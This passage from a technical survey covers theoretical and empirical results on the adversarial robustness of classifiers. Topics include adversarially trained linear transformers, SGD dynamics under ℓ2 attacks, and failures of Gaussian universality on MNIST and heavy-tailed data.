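*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) proves a result for a very different architecture, the linear transformer. A transformer can learn in context, which means that it receives n labelled examples and a new input, and predicts the new input's label without changing its weights. A linear transformer is a simplified version with no softmax in its attention layers. Kumano trains it on T tasks, each with two opposite Gaussian classes. All tasks share the same mean μ and covariance Σ, up to a random rotation, and an ℓ2 adversary perturbs only the new input.

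The most robust classifier for one task is linear, with weights (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ before rotation, where λ grows with the budget. A linear transformer can build these weights from the examples if it has at least r layers, where r is the number of distinct eigenvalues of Σ whose directions contain part of μ. After adversarial training, its robust error on a new task exceeds the best possible one by at most a constant times

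1/√T + 1/n.

Ordinary training leaves a fixed gap when r is 2 or more, even with unlimited tasks and examples. In simulations with d = 100 and r = 10, a ten-layer model trained on 40,000 tasks essentially reached the optimum, and a two-layer model came close. Six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention also benefited. On pairs of classes from the Caltech-256 photograph collection, adversarial training reduced the error under attack from 76.2% to 37.6% but raised the error without an attack from 22.0% to 25.4%.

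The constant in the theorem depends on d, so the result applies as the number of examples grows with d fixed, not in the proportional limit. The simulated tasks had up to 100,000 examples for 100 features, so α reached 1,000.

The exact curve is already available in one case, when Σ is the identity. A single layer is then enough, and with the weights Kumano uses in the proof, its score is a positive multiple of the averaging classifier's score. The formula for averaging therefore applies, with α now set by the number of examples in the prompt. Deeper linear transformers combine the average with powers of the examples' covariance matrix. Random matrix theory may well yield a formula for these too, but Kumano's paper doesn't contain one.

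### Random networks without training

Theorems about untrained networks cover much deeper architectures. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) extends a series of results on fully connected networks to convolutional ones, with a shorter proof based on symmetry. Rotating the input of a network with random first-layer weights is statistically equivalent to drawing new weights. If the activations are odd functions, x and −x get opposite answers, so each answer covers half the sphere containing x. In high dimensions, nearly every point of a sphere is very close to any set that covers half of it. Most inputs are therefore close to a point with the other answer.

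The theorem applies to fully connected networks with odd activations and an even number d of inputs. Unless the score at x is exactly zero, the network's answer changes within a distance of t‖x‖/√(d − 2) from x with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t²/32). A probability of 90% requires t to be about 9.8. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, the distance is then about 18% of ‖x‖.

The bound has the right order in d, but it can be far from the true distance. For a random linear function, which also satisfies the theorem's conditions, one can calculate the distance exactly. In 90% of cases the answer changes within 3.0% of the length, a sixth of the bound. Predicting an error curve requires the share of inputs whose answer changes within each distance, and a bound that is off by a factor of six does not provide it.

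An untrained network also has a standard error of 50%, and the theorem involves no sampling ratio or training budget. For the random linear function on standard Gaussian inputs, the robust error under an ℓ2 attack is Φ(ε), which matches the hidden-rule formula at zero overlap. Training creates the overlap and makes the weights depend on particular directions in the data, so the rotation argument no longer applies.

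## Classifiers trained by stochastic gradient descent

The min-max theorem describes the exact minimizer of a training problem, whatever algorithm finds it. Engineers rarely reach that minimizer. They use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss on one training example or a small batch and moves the weights a short step against that gradient, and they stop after a finite number of steps. The robust error then depends on the starting point, the number of steps and the learning rate, which sets the step length, but the min-max equations include none of these.

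Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyzes SGD training against an ℓ2 adversary on two Gaussian classes, with each example used once. The analysis predicts the robust risk, the average loss on fresh inputs after the adversary makes the worst allowed change to each, at every moment of training.

### From single steps to differential equations

Take the two classes x = yμ + z with independent standard noise, the logistic loss and a training budget ε. One step of SGD replaces θ by

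θ + (γ/d) c ( yx − εθ/‖θ‖ ), with c = 1/(1 + e^T) and T = y⟨x, θ⟩ − ε‖θ‖.

Here γ is the learning rate and c is the coefficient from the earlier sections, which is large for examples that the classifier gets wrong under attack. The term with ε comes from the adversary and shrinks the weights.

Let t be the number of steps divided by d. Each step uses a new example, so t is also the sampling ratio α, and a curve of error over training time is also a curve of error against the amount of data.

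A single step changes the inner product a = ⟨μ, θ⟩ by a random amount of order 1/d. Over td steps the average changes add up to something of order 1, while the random deviations largely cancel and leave only about 1/√d. The squared length b² = ‖θ‖² behaves the same way, with one addition. Each step also adds its own squared length, about γ²c²/d, which is always positive and so does not cancel. In the limit, Sabelli's equations for this case reduce to two:

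da/dt = γ( ‖μ‖² E c − ka ),

d(b²)/dt = 2γ( a E c − kb² ) + γ² E c², with k = E[c(1 − c)] + ε E c/b.

The averages are over a fresh example, whose lowered score T is Gaussian with mean a − εb and standard deviation b, so the right-hand sides depend only on a and b. A computer can solve the equations from any starting point. The robust risk at time t is the average of log(1 + e^(−T)). The robust error at a test budget ε_test is Φ(ε_test − a/b), which is the formula for a known classifier.

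When features are correlated, the spread of the score differs from ‖θ‖. Two equations are no longer enough, because the weights change at a different speed in each direction. Sabelli uses a set of equations for each eigenvector of the covariance, so the number of equations grows with d. The two classes may have different covariance matrices, as long as the matrices share the same eigenvectors.

The approach extends earlier work on SGD without an adversary. *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* (2022) showed that the training loss and risk of SGD concentrate on a deterministic curve for problems such as linear regression. In *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes*, Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues (2023) derived differential equations that allow general covariance and cover a wider class of models, including logistic regression. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear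 Networks* (2026) showed that the same scaling of time also works for some models that are not linear in their trained parameters.

### How closely single runs follow the curve

Sabelli proves that over any fixed interval of t, the largest gap between a run and the predicted curve is at most a constant times d^(−p), for any p below 1/2. With p close to 1/2, multiplying the number of features, d, by 100 reduces the bound almost tenfold. The probability that a run exceeds the bound falls faster than any power of 1/d. The theorem also covers other smooth functions of the same statistics, including the robust error as long as the weights stay away from zero.

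Two simulations test this, each with 30 runs, a learning rate of 0.3 and variances that follow a power law across directions. One uses least squares with a budget of 0.3, and the other uses logistic regression on two classes with a budget of 0.1. In both, the full range of robust risk across the runs narrows around the predicted curve as d increases. This is a stricter test than the earlier simulations, which averaged over many trials, because it shows how far a single run can stray. The data are Gaussian, as the theorem assumes.

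### What a constant learning rate costs a classifier

If γ stays constant, the two equations for logistic regression eventually come to rest. Setting both derivatives to zero shows that the final robust error equals that of the averaging classifier at a sampling ratio of

α_eff = (2/(γk)) · (E c)² / E c².

For an exact minimizer, the same formula holds with α in place of 2/(γk). With a constant learning rate, each step slightly shrinks the contribution of all earlier examples, so additional data eventually stop helping.

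For small γ and ε below ‖μ‖, the formula simplifies to

α_eff ≈ (8/γ)(1 − ε/‖μ‖).

With ‖μ‖ = 2, γ = 0.3 and a training budget of 1, α_eff is about 13. The robust error at a test budget of 1 then settles at 16.3%, compared with an optimum of 15.9%. Training without an adversary at the same learning rate doubles α_eff to about 27 and gives an error of 16.1%. The adversary shrinks the weights' component along μ more than it reduces the noise from the gradient steps, so the weights align less closely with μ. The extra error is small here, and a learning rate that decreases over time would remove it.

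A short run can reach a lower error than the exact minimizer. If ordinary logistic training starts very close to zero with a small γ, then c is close to 1/2 for every example as long as the weights remain small, and the weights are about γα/2 times those of the averaging classifier. Averaging is the best linear rule for such data, so continuing to the minimum of the training loss would raise the error.

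### Least squares as ridge regression with moving settings

Sabelli's most detailed results are for least squares, where the output is a number y = ⟨x, θ\*⟩ plus possible noise, and the inputs come from one Gaussian with mean zero. Write s for the root mean squared error on unaltered inputs. As in the earlier regression results, the robust risk is s² + 2√(2/π) εs‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖². (Sabelli's risks are half as large.) Its gradient pulls the weights partly toward θ\* and partly toward zero, and the balance depends on a single ratio,

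q = ‖θ‖/s.

The average step is exactly that of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², if the learning rate and the penalty strength are

γ_eff = γ( 1 + √(2/π) εq ) and λ_eff = ( ε² + √(2/π) ε/q ) / ( 1 + √(2/π) εq ).

The learning rate and the penalty both change during training. When the weights are short and the fit is poor, q is small, the learning rate is close to γ, and the penalty is strong. As the fit improves relative to the length of the weights, the learning rate increases and the penalty weakens. A fixed penalty cannot reproduce this path, even if it leads to the same minimizer.

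The random part of the steps differs slightly between the two methods. Sabelli bounds the resulting difference in risk over a fixed time by a constant times ε²(1/2 − 1/π). With 800 features, the predicted paths of the two methods were very similar.

### Why no constant rate gives steady progress

In ordinary least squares without label noise, the error on every example is zero at θ\*, so the SGD steps are zero there too. Any constant learning rate below 2d/Tr(Σ), where Tr(Σ) is the sum of the feature variances, then brings the weights steadily closer to θ\*. According to *Exact Risk Curves of signSGD in High-Dimensions* (2024), the amount by which ordinary SGD's final risk exceeds the noise level is proportional to the variance of the label noise, so it is zero without noise.

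Sabelli concludes that, with an adversary, no constant learning rate guarantees a steady approach to the robust minimizer, even when the labels are exact. The average step at the minimizer is zero, but the worst-case error on a typical example is not, so individual steps still move the weights. Close enough to the minimizer, this random movement outweighs the average pull toward it. The largest learning rate that still reduces the distance therefore shrinks to zero as the weights approach the minimizer.

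For a worked example, take independent features with variance 1, exact labels, ‖θ\*‖ = 1 and ε = 1. The robust minimizer is then θ\*/2, with a robust risk of 0.90. Solving the equations for γ = 0.3 and a random starting vector of length 1 gives:

| Examples per feature (t) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted robust risk | 5.26 | 1.68 | 1.15 | 1.08 | 1.06 |

This run ends up slightly worse than always predicting zero, which has a robust risk of 1. In this example the final risk is 0.90/(1 − γ/2). Lowering γ to 0.1 reduces it to 0.95 but requires roughly three times as many training examples. The excess over 0.90 is exactly what label noise of variance 0.90 would cause in ordinary least squares at the same learning rate.

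Sabelli also studies two learning rates that adapt at each step. The Polyak step size reduces the distance to the robust minimizer as fast as possible, and exact line search reduces the robust risk as fast as possible. Both depend on properties of the data distribution that a practitioner doesn't know, so they serve as benchmarks. When the variances of the features are nearly equal, the two perform similarly. When the variances differ widely and the budget is small, line search can choose much shorter steps, because most of the remaining error lies in directions of low variance. A larger budget reduces this difference, since the effective penalty adds the same amount to every variance.

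### The fixed-point equation for the final state

With a constant learning rate, the final state follows from the limit of q. Let v_j be the variance of the inputs along the j-th eigenvector, and let θ\*_j be the component of θ\* in that direction. Given q, the penalty λ_eff is known, and the average weight in direction j settles at

w_j = v_j θ\*_j / (v_j + λ_eff),

which is the ridge solution. It keeps the signal almost intact where v_j is much larger than the penalty and nearly removes it where v_j is much smaller. The steps add noise with variance γρv_j/(2dD_j) to this weight, where ρ is the robust risk and D_j = (γ_eff/γ)(v_j + λ_eff). Adding up all directions gives the squared length and, if the labels are exact, the squared error:

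‖θ‖² = Σ w_j² + (γρ/2d) Σ v_j/D_j,

s² = Σ v_j(w_j − θ\*_j)² + (γρ/2d) Σ v_j²/D_j.

The ratio of the two must equal the q² we started from. Since ρ is s² times a known function of q, we can eliminate s² and solve a single equation for q.

Sabelli describes the final weights as the solution of a ridge regression problem. This is accurate in each direction separately, because the noise in any one direction vanishes as d grows. But the total noise over all d directions does not vanish at a fixed learning rate. In the example with γ = 0.3, the final weights have a squared length of 0.29, whereas the ridge solution has 0.25.

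As γ goes to zero, the noise disappears and the final state becomes the robust minimizer, which takes one of three forms separated by two values of the budget ε. With exact labels and independent features of variance 1, the minimizer is θ\* up to ε = 0.80, a shrunken copy of θ\* between 0.80 and 1.25, and zero from 1.25 upward. If the variances differ, the intermediate form is a ridge solution that shrinks the directions with low variance the most.

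The equation has only one admissible solution unless the budget exceeds about 109 times the smallest nonzero standard deviation √v_j, which is a weak restriction when the variances are similar. Sabelli's assumption that q converges is a more serious gap. The paper proves only that q stays between fixed positive bounds, but in simulations with 800 features q converged for a range of learning rates, budgets and power laws, and the fixed-point equation correctly predicted its limit. The concentration theorem covers only fixed stretches of time, so it does not by itself guarantee that a very long run at finite d stays near the predicted final state.

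### Assumptions compared with the min-max route

The differential equations apply even if training does not reach a minimizer. The concentration theorem does not require a convex loss, because its proof follows the weights step by step and never exchanges a minimum and a maximum. The class means also need not be eigenvectors of the covariance, an assumption that Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi made.

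Gaussian inputs and a single linear score remain necessary because together they make the average effect of a step depend on only a few statistics of the weights. The covariance eigenvalues must stay bounded as d grows, which Taheri and colleagues also required.

Using each example once is a new restriction, and probably the most important one in practice, since most image classifiers train for many passes over the same data. Because every example is fresh, its loss just before the step is an unbiased estimate of the robust risk. Training never returns to an example to fit it more closely, so the equations cannot describe robust separability, or the rise in robust error that Donhauser and colleagues found when training continued to a perfect fit. Sabelli cites exact results for SGD with repeated passes, but an adversarial version would have to track how the weights depend on the examples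 already used.

The method is also limited to ℓ2 budgets because it tracks quadratic functions of the weights. These include the squared length ‖θ‖² but not the ℓ1 norm that matters for an ℓ∞ attack. To handle ℓ∞ attacks, the equations would have to follow the whole distribution of the weights over time. For now, the min-max equations are the better choice for ℓ∞ training on data that the algorithm can revisit, while the differential equations are preferable for a single pass under an ℓ2 budget, especially for choosing a learning rate or a stopping time.

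## Handwritten digits and other non-Gaussian data

The min-max equations and the differential equations for SGD both assume Gaussian inputs, but real inputs are seldom Gaussian. Most pixels of an MNIST digit, for example, are nearly black or white. A formula for Gaussian data can still give the right error for other data if the error depends on the input distribution only through its mean and covariance, a property called Gaussian universality. Where it holds, an engineer can estimate the mean and covariance from examples and put them into the formula.

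### Universality of performance, score and minimizer

Researchers use the word "universality" for several properties. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) separates them. Performance universality means that the error stays the same in the limit when Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance replace the real ones. Score universality means that the score of a fresh input tends to a Gaussian distribution. Minimizer universality means that the trained weights behave like a Gaussian vector. With two classes, the natural comparison uses a separate Gaussian for each class.

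The averaging classifier shows why one might expect these properties, and how some can hold while others fail. The model is still x = yμ + z, but the entries of z are now independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 that need not be Gaussian. The weight on feature j is μ_j plus an average of n noise values, one from each training example. The central limit theorem makes this average nearly Gaussian when n is large, so minimizer universality holds.

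The score of a fresh input contains the noise Σ θ_j z_j, which is a sum over features instead of examples. This noise is also nearly Gaussian if many features contribute and none dominates. If all entries of μ have the same size, every weight is of order 1/√d and the condition holds. But if a single feature carries the whole signal, its weight is about ‖μ‖ and the term ‖μ‖z₁ keeps the shape of z₁'s distribution, so for non-Gaussian data the score is not Gaussian even though the weights are.

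### Conditions on the trained weights

The argument is harder for logistic or hinge training because the weights depend on the noise in a complicated way. *Universality of empirical risk minimization* (Montanari and Saeed, 2022) makes it rigorous for a large class of training problems in the proportional limit. The loss on each example must depend on the weights only through the example's score, or through a fixed number of scores if the model has several weight vectors, but the loss need not be convex.

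Montanari and Saeed's central notion is a domain of Gaussianity, a set of weight vectors for which the score of a fresh input has the same limiting distribution as the score of a Gaussian input with matching mean and covariance. If the training problem has a minimizer in such a set, the minimum training loss has the same limit as for Gaussian data. They describe this condition as essentially necessary.

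The condition's requirements depend on the inputs. Suppose that x = Σ^(1/2)z, where the entries of z are independent and sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's up to a constant. The domain then contains the weight vectors of bounded length for which the largest entry of Σ^(1/2)θ tends to zero, so that no single term dominates the sum. When there are more features than examples and no penalty, a suitable minimizer provably exists whenever one of bounded length exists, under mild conditions on the covariance.

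Two problems can have the same minimum training loss at quite different weights, so their test errors can differ. In their proof, Montanari and Saeed therefore add s times the test error to the training loss and track how the minimum changes with s. The derivative of the minimum at s = 0 is the test error of the trained weights. Because the minimum is universal for every s, the test error is also universal if this derivative exists. This works, for example, for a convex loss with a strongly convex penalty such as a multiple of ‖θ‖².

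The result was checked on 200 examples, using features from two kinds of random network. Averaged over 100 runs, the training and test errors were close to those for Gaussian features with the same covariance, even though the training problem was not convex. One of the two kinds, the neural tangent features, consists of roughly d² features that are all functions of the same d variables, so the feature vectors lie on a thin curved surface that a Gaussian vector would almost never hit. The score is still close to Gaussian if the weights are spread over the whole network, but not if they all belong to one hidden unit.

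### Adversarial training with noise of ±1

Taheri and colleagues tested whether their formula for robust error holds when the noise is not Gaussian. They kept the two class means and replaced each Gaussian noise entry with an independent random sign, +1 or −1, which has the same mean and variance. They used an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 1/√d in both training and testing. Both the standard and the robust errors matched the curves computed for Gaussian noise. They conjectured that their formulas for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks hold for sub-Gaussian data in general, and left the proof to future work.

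This test barely challenges the assumption that the score is Gaussian, because a sum of 200 random signs with weights of comparable size is almost exactly Gaussian. For weights with Gaussian entries, the leading correction to the central limit theorem changes the predicted error by less than 0.1 percentage points, too little to see on a plot. The agreement is better evidence about the training step, where the noise must also produce weights with the same overlap, length and ℓ1 norm as Gaussian noise does.

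The conjecture appears to have no published proof. Hassani and Javanmard proved a Gaussian equivalence for random features under adversarial training, but they assumed Gaussian inputs. Montanari and Saeed's theorem does not apply directly because the adversarial loss depends on the dual norm as well as the scores.

For a linear classifier there seems to be a way round this. Fix a number N and minimize

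(1/n) Σ ℓ( y_i⟨x_i, θ⟩ − εN ) over all θ with ‖θ‖_q ≤ N,

then choose the best N. Since the loss is decreasing, setting N above the actual norm only makes it larger, so the result is the same as in adversarial training. For each fixed N, the loss depends on the weights only through the scores again, and the norm has become a constraint. The minimum of the adversarial training loss should therefore be universal whenever the trained weights are sufficiently spread out. To reach the robust error, one would also need the limit of ‖θ‖_q. Adding a small multiple of the norm to the training loss and differentiating, as Montanari and Saeed do with the test error, might supply it.

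### Informative factors that remain visible in the score

The conjecture cannot be true for every sub-Gaussian distribution. Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, analyze a model in which it is clear what goes wrong. An input is a combination of d fixed directions v_k,

x = Σ (y s_k + e_k) v_k,

where the e_k are independent, symmetric noises with variance 1. A small fixed number q of the factors are informative, with a signal s_k > 0. The remaining factors have s_k = 0 and carry only noise. If all the e_k are Gaussian, this is the familiar mixture of two Gaussian classes.

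Mai and Liao train with a smooth convex loss and a penalty on ‖θ‖², without an adversary. Using the leave-one-out method of their earlier paper, they show that the signed score of a fresh input behaves like

m + σG + ψ₁e₁ + … + ψ_q e_q,

where G is a standard Gaussian number and a system of equations supplies the constants. The thousands of uninformative factors each receive a small weight, and their sum merges into the Gaussian term σG whatever their individual distributions are. An informative factor receives a weight that does not shrink as d grows, because the classifier relies on it. Its noise therefore stays in the score with its own shape.

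Mai and Liao state that the Gaussian formulas give the right training and test errors if and only if the noises of the informative factors are Gaussian. They illustrate this with 600 examples, 200 features and a single informative factor. The scores stayed Gaussian when the other 199 factors had uniform noise, but not when only the informative factor did.

The same construction gives a counterexample to the broadest form of the conjecture. Here μ is spread evenly over all features, and the noise is ±1 along the direction of μ and Gaussian in all other directions. The inputs are sub-Gaussian and have the same mean and covariance as in the standard model. But the score of any classifier that has learned something about μ contains a ±1 term, so the Gaussian formula cannot be right at every budget. In the experiment of Taheri and colleagues, each feature had its own independent sign and only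 a small share of the signal, so no such term remained in the score. A version of the conjecture for independent features and a spread-out signal remains plausible.

The training loss also matters here. With the square loss, (y − ⟨x, θ⟩)²/2, the trained weights have the same limiting distribution as those from Gaussian data, because the equations involve only means and variances. The classification error still differs because the new inputs are not Gaussian. Other losses can adapt to the shape of the noise. With 800 examples, 200 features and ±1 noise in the stronger of two informative factors, logistic training was more accurate than the square loss, even with the best possible penalty for the square loss. Logistic training had no such advantage on the matching Gaussian data. An engineer who used the Gaussian formula to choose a loss could therefore pick the less accurate one.

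### Digits 3 and 6 against 4 and 7

Yaakoubi and colleagues drop the factor structure and allow a broad class of inputs, including smooth transformations of Gaussian variables. They split the trained weights into their average θ̄ over training sets and a random fluctuation around it. For a fresh input x they obtain

⟨x, θ⟩ ≈ ⟨x, θ̄⟩ + σz,

with z a standard Gaussian number independent of x and its label. The fluctuation spreads over so many directions that its contribution to the score is Gaussian for nearly every input. The average θ̄, on the other hand, points in one definite direction, and the projection of the inputs onto it can have any shape. The score is Gaussian in the limit if and only if this projection is. When an input is the sum of a structured part and independent Gaussian noise, only the structured part can make the score non-Gaussian.

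One test used MNIST, with the digits 3 and 6 as one class, 4 and 7 as the other, and raw pixels as features. The histogram of scores was clearly not Gaussian, and the formula above reproduced it well. The corrected performance predictions followed the measurements, while predictions that assumed a Gaussian score were off by a significant margin. The performance of a classifier trained and tested on artificial Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the digits also differed significantly from the measured values.

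One likely reason for the failure is that each class contains two different digits. The average weight vector may give 3s and 6s different typical scores, so the scores within a class can form two clusters. The Gaussian formula might be more accurate on a task with one digit per class. The earlier MNIST checks of consistent errors and of penalties used such tasks, but they tested only trends and rankings, so they do not show whether it is.

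The theory behind the corrected predictions is not fully proved, because it rests on a conjectured extension of the convex Gaussian min-max theorem to non-Gaussian data matrices. The score formula also assumes minimizer universality, to which Yaakoubi and colleagues know of no counterexample in the proportional limit. The loss must be smooth, which excludes the hinge loss, and the penalty must be strongly convex. All their results concern standard error and ordinary training.

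The equations still give a robust error for a classifier trained in the ordinary way. Under an ℓ2 attack, this error is the probability that y⟨x, θ̄⟩ + σz is at most ε‖θ‖, and the equations also determine the length ‖θ‖. However, a mean and a covariance are no longer enough for the calculation. It needs the distribution of the inputs along θ̄, which for images has to come from data.

### Why robust error is a harder test

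The standard error is the share of signed scores below zero, so it depends on the score's cumulative distribution only at zero. The robust error is the share below ε‖θ‖_q, so a curve of robust error against ε depends on the distribution over a range of values. A Gaussian approximation may be good at zero and poor elsewhere.

Take weights of length 1 and a signed score of

1.789 + 0.9r + 0.436z,

where r is +1 or −1 with equal probability and z is an independent standard Gaussian number. This is very nearly the score of the averaging classifier for ‖μ‖ = 2 and α = 1 when the noise along μ is ±1 and all other noise is Gaussian. The variance is 0.81 + 0.19 = 1, so the matched Gaussian has mean 1.789 and standard deviation 1. It gives the errors that the averaging formula gave earlier. Under an ℓ2 attack the true error is the average over the two values of r:

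½ Φ( (ε − 0.889)/0.436 ) + ½ Φ( (ε − 2.689)/0.436 ).

| Budget ε | Matched Gaussian | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 9.9% | 9.3% |
| 1 | 21.5% | 30.0% |
| 1.5 | 38.6% | 46.1% |
| 2 | 58.4% | 52.6% |

The scores form two clusters, centred at 0.889 and 2.689. Without an adversary, the centre of the lower cluster is about two of that cluster's standard deviations above zero, so the classifier makes few mistakes. A budget of ε = 1 moves the threshold just past that centre, so more than half of the lower cluster's inputs are misclassified. The Gaussian formula overestimates the error at ε = 0, is nearly right at ε = 0.5 and underestimates it at ε = 1.

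Correcting the formula with a measured standard error makes the prediction less accurate. A Gaussian score with standard deviation 1 and an error of 1.0% has a mean of about 2.31, which gives a predicted robust error of 9.5% at ε = 1, less than a third of the true value. The standard error determines the whole ℓ2 curve for Gaussian classes with independent features, but it is misleading here.

More training data does not make the Gaussian formula accurate either. With unlimited data, averaging recovers the direction of μ exactly and the Gaussian part of the score disappears, leaving signed scores of exactly 1 or 3. The robust error is zero for every budget ε below 1 and jumps to 50% at ε = 1, where the Gaussian formula gives 15.9%.

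The same difficulty appears in regression, where performance universality is at its strongest. Yaakoubi and colleagues show that the standard risk of ridge regression with a linear target depends only on the mean and covariance of the inputs, even if the score is not Gaussian. In their simulation, with 50 examples and 30 features with two-peaked distributions, the Gaussian prediction was right for the square loss but failed once they mixed some absolute error into the loss.

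The robust risk under an ℓ2 attack does not have this protection, because it includes the average absolute residual, E|y − ⟨x, θ⟩|, which is √(2/π) times the root mean square only if the residual is Gaussian. If the residual took two opposite values, the average would be 25% larger than for a Gaussian residual with the same root mean square. With ε‖θ‖ equal to the root mean square residual, the robust risk would then be about 11% higher than the Gaussian formula predicts, even though the predicted standard risk would be exactly right.

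Predicting the error under an ℓ∞ attack also requires the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which the scores of unaltered inputs do not determine. In an extreme example from MNIST, a corner pixel is black in every image, so its weight has no effect on the scores, the training loss or the standard error. An ℓ∞ adversary can brighten that pixel, however, and the full magnitude of the weight then adds to the attack's effect. A penalty on the weights removes such weights, but training without one can leave them at their random starting values.

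Minimizer universality would help predict the norm. Yaakoubi and colleagues prove that quantities such as ‖θ‖₁/√d hardly vary between training sets, and if each weight is Gaussian with a known mean and variance, the norm is a sum of simple averages. Their proof covers only ordinary training with a smooth loss. Training against an ℓ∞ adversary sets many weights exactly to zero, so the weights are not Gaussian even when the data are. In that case, one would need to prove that the weights have the same distribution as they would with Gaussian data.

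An engineer can check for this problem by training only one linear classifier and plotting its held-out signed scores for each class. The scores should look Gaussian between zero and the largest shift ε‖θ‖_q of interest. If they do not, the Gaussian curves for other sampling ratios and training budgets are suspect too.

### Heavy tails

The theorems of Montanari and Saeed require light tails, but Mai and Liao need only bounded fourth moments, and noise in the uninformative factors still averages out. A random scale shared by all features of an input is a bigger problem than heavy tails in single, independent features, because it multiplies every term in a sum of features and so does not average out.

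Mai and Liao summarize two earlier results on inputs of this kind. El Karoui studied ridge-penalized regression on vectors with independent entries multiplied by a random scale. The limiting error depended on the distribution of the scale but not on the distribution of the entries. Adomaityte and colleagues found the same dependence on the scale's distribution for two Gaussian classes whose variance changes at random from input to input.

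The averaging classifier shows the size of the effect. Let each input have its own noise variance v, with an average of 1. The limits of ‖θ‖ and ⟨μ, θ⟩ do not change, so s = ‖μ‖²/√(‖μ‖² + 1/α) is the same as before. But the spread of the score now differs between inputs, and for an ℓ2 attack

robust error → E Φ( (ε − s)/√v ).

Suppose that 90% of inputs have v = 0.5 and the other 10% have v = 5.5. For ‖μ‖ = 2 and α = 1, the error is 2.7% without an attack and 15.6% at ε = 1. The Gaussian formula is too pessimistic here, predicting 3.7% and 21.5%. For ‖μ‖ = 4, where errors come only from the far tail, the formula is much too optimistic. It predicts an error of 0.005% without an attack, but the true value is 0.49%, about a hundred times as high.

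This kind of failure is easier to repair than the two-peaked one. For inputs of a given scale, the score is Gaussian again, so one can average the Gaussian formula over the distribution of scales, as was done here. One can also detect the problem before training. In high dimensions, centred inputs with independent entries of equal variance all have nearly the same length, so a wide range of lengths suggests that the entries of each input share a scale that varies between inputs. Photographs probably have such a scale because they differ in contrast. If the variance is infinite, no Gaussian matches the data, and a theory based on means and covariances does not apply.

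### Training budgets that overwhelm the data

A simple model can also mislead about the qualitative effects of adversarial training. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) gives an example about standard error after training against a very strong ℓ∞ adversary. Suppose that feature j has mean μ_j > 0 in class +1 and −μ_j in class −1. If the training budget ε exceeds 2μ_j, the adversary can push the typical input past the centre of the other class, so the training data look mislabelled, but the classifier still learns.

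This happens because gradient descent takes steps of unequal size. With the linear loss −y⟨x, θ⟩ and a learning rate γ, an average step raises a negative weight by γ(ε + μ_j) and lowers a positive one by γ(ε − μ_j). The weight keeps crossing zero, but it spends more time on the positive side because it falls in smaller steps than it rises. At ε = 1.5μ_j it is positive five times as often as negative. With 100 features, all with mean 1 and variance 1, Hayes obtained perfect test accuracy at budgets of 1.5, 2 and 4 for the linear, logistic and hinge losses. At a budget of 10, accuracy with the linear and logistic losses still averaged between 80% and 90%.

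Hayes then trained a ResNet-18, a standard deep image network, on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets of 127/255 and 255/255. Its test accuracy on unaltered images never rose above 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes. Hayes concludes that insights from adversarial training on simple data do not always transfer to other datasets.

The Gaussian example is an unusually easy problem, since the class means have length 10 while the noise in any direction has standard deviation 1. It also doesn't describe the exact minimizer of the training loss, which is θ = 0 at these budgets. The accuracy comes from the small movements around zero that a constant learning rate produces. A linear classifier can still classify inputs when its weight vector is very short, but a deep network can settle on the same output for every image. It can do no better than this against an adversary with a budget of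 127/255, which is enough to turn almost any picture a uniform grey.

The warning also applies to Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's finding that a larger ℓ2 training budget keeps lowering the standard error until the weights vanish. That gain also depends on a linear classifier whose direction improves while its weights shrink toward zero, and the CIFAR-10 result gives no reason to expect the same gain from an image network.

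## Deep image classifiers: formulas compared with attacks

No exact formula exists for the adversarial error of deep image networks whose layers have all been trained, so researchers have looked for approximations that take less computation than an attack or can be made before training. The oldest of these treat a trained network as linear near each image.

### A flat boundary inferred from noise

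Random noise also makes image networks err. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this error rate to predict the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Suppose that the wrong answers around an image are everything beyond a flat boundary at ℓ2 distance D, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters. It is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are, so the noisy image crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−D/σ). Solving for D gives

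D = −σ Φ⁻¹(error rate in noise).

A network with an error rate of 1% under noise with σ = 0.1 should therefore have an error at distance 0.23. On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 features, this noise has a typical length of 5.54, so the nearest error should be more than 20 times closer to the original image than the noisy images used to measure the error rate.

To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found the σ that gave each test image a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent found. For several networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, most points lay near the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with distances greater than predicted.

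The formula can be rough for single images. For one CIFAR-10 image, it predicted a distance of 0.081, and the attack found an error at 0.159. (The inputs printed in the paper, σ = 0.04 and a rate of 0.21%, give 0.114. A rate of 2.1% would give 0.081, so the printed rate may have a misplaced decimal point.) For one ImageNet image, the formula predicted 0.246, and the attack found an error at 0.189. The ImageNet result is stronger evidence that the formula is inaccurate, because it shows that an error exists closer than predicted. The CIFAR-10 attack may have overlooked a closer error.

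Both predictions were for errors into a single wrong class. On the same ImageNet picture, an attack that could target any class succeeded at a distance of 0.024, a tenth of what was predicted. If the class it reached also had a flat boundary, noise of the same strength would land in that class 38% of the time. The formula should therefore use the total error rate in noise, because the rate for one class can badly overstate the distance to the nearest error.

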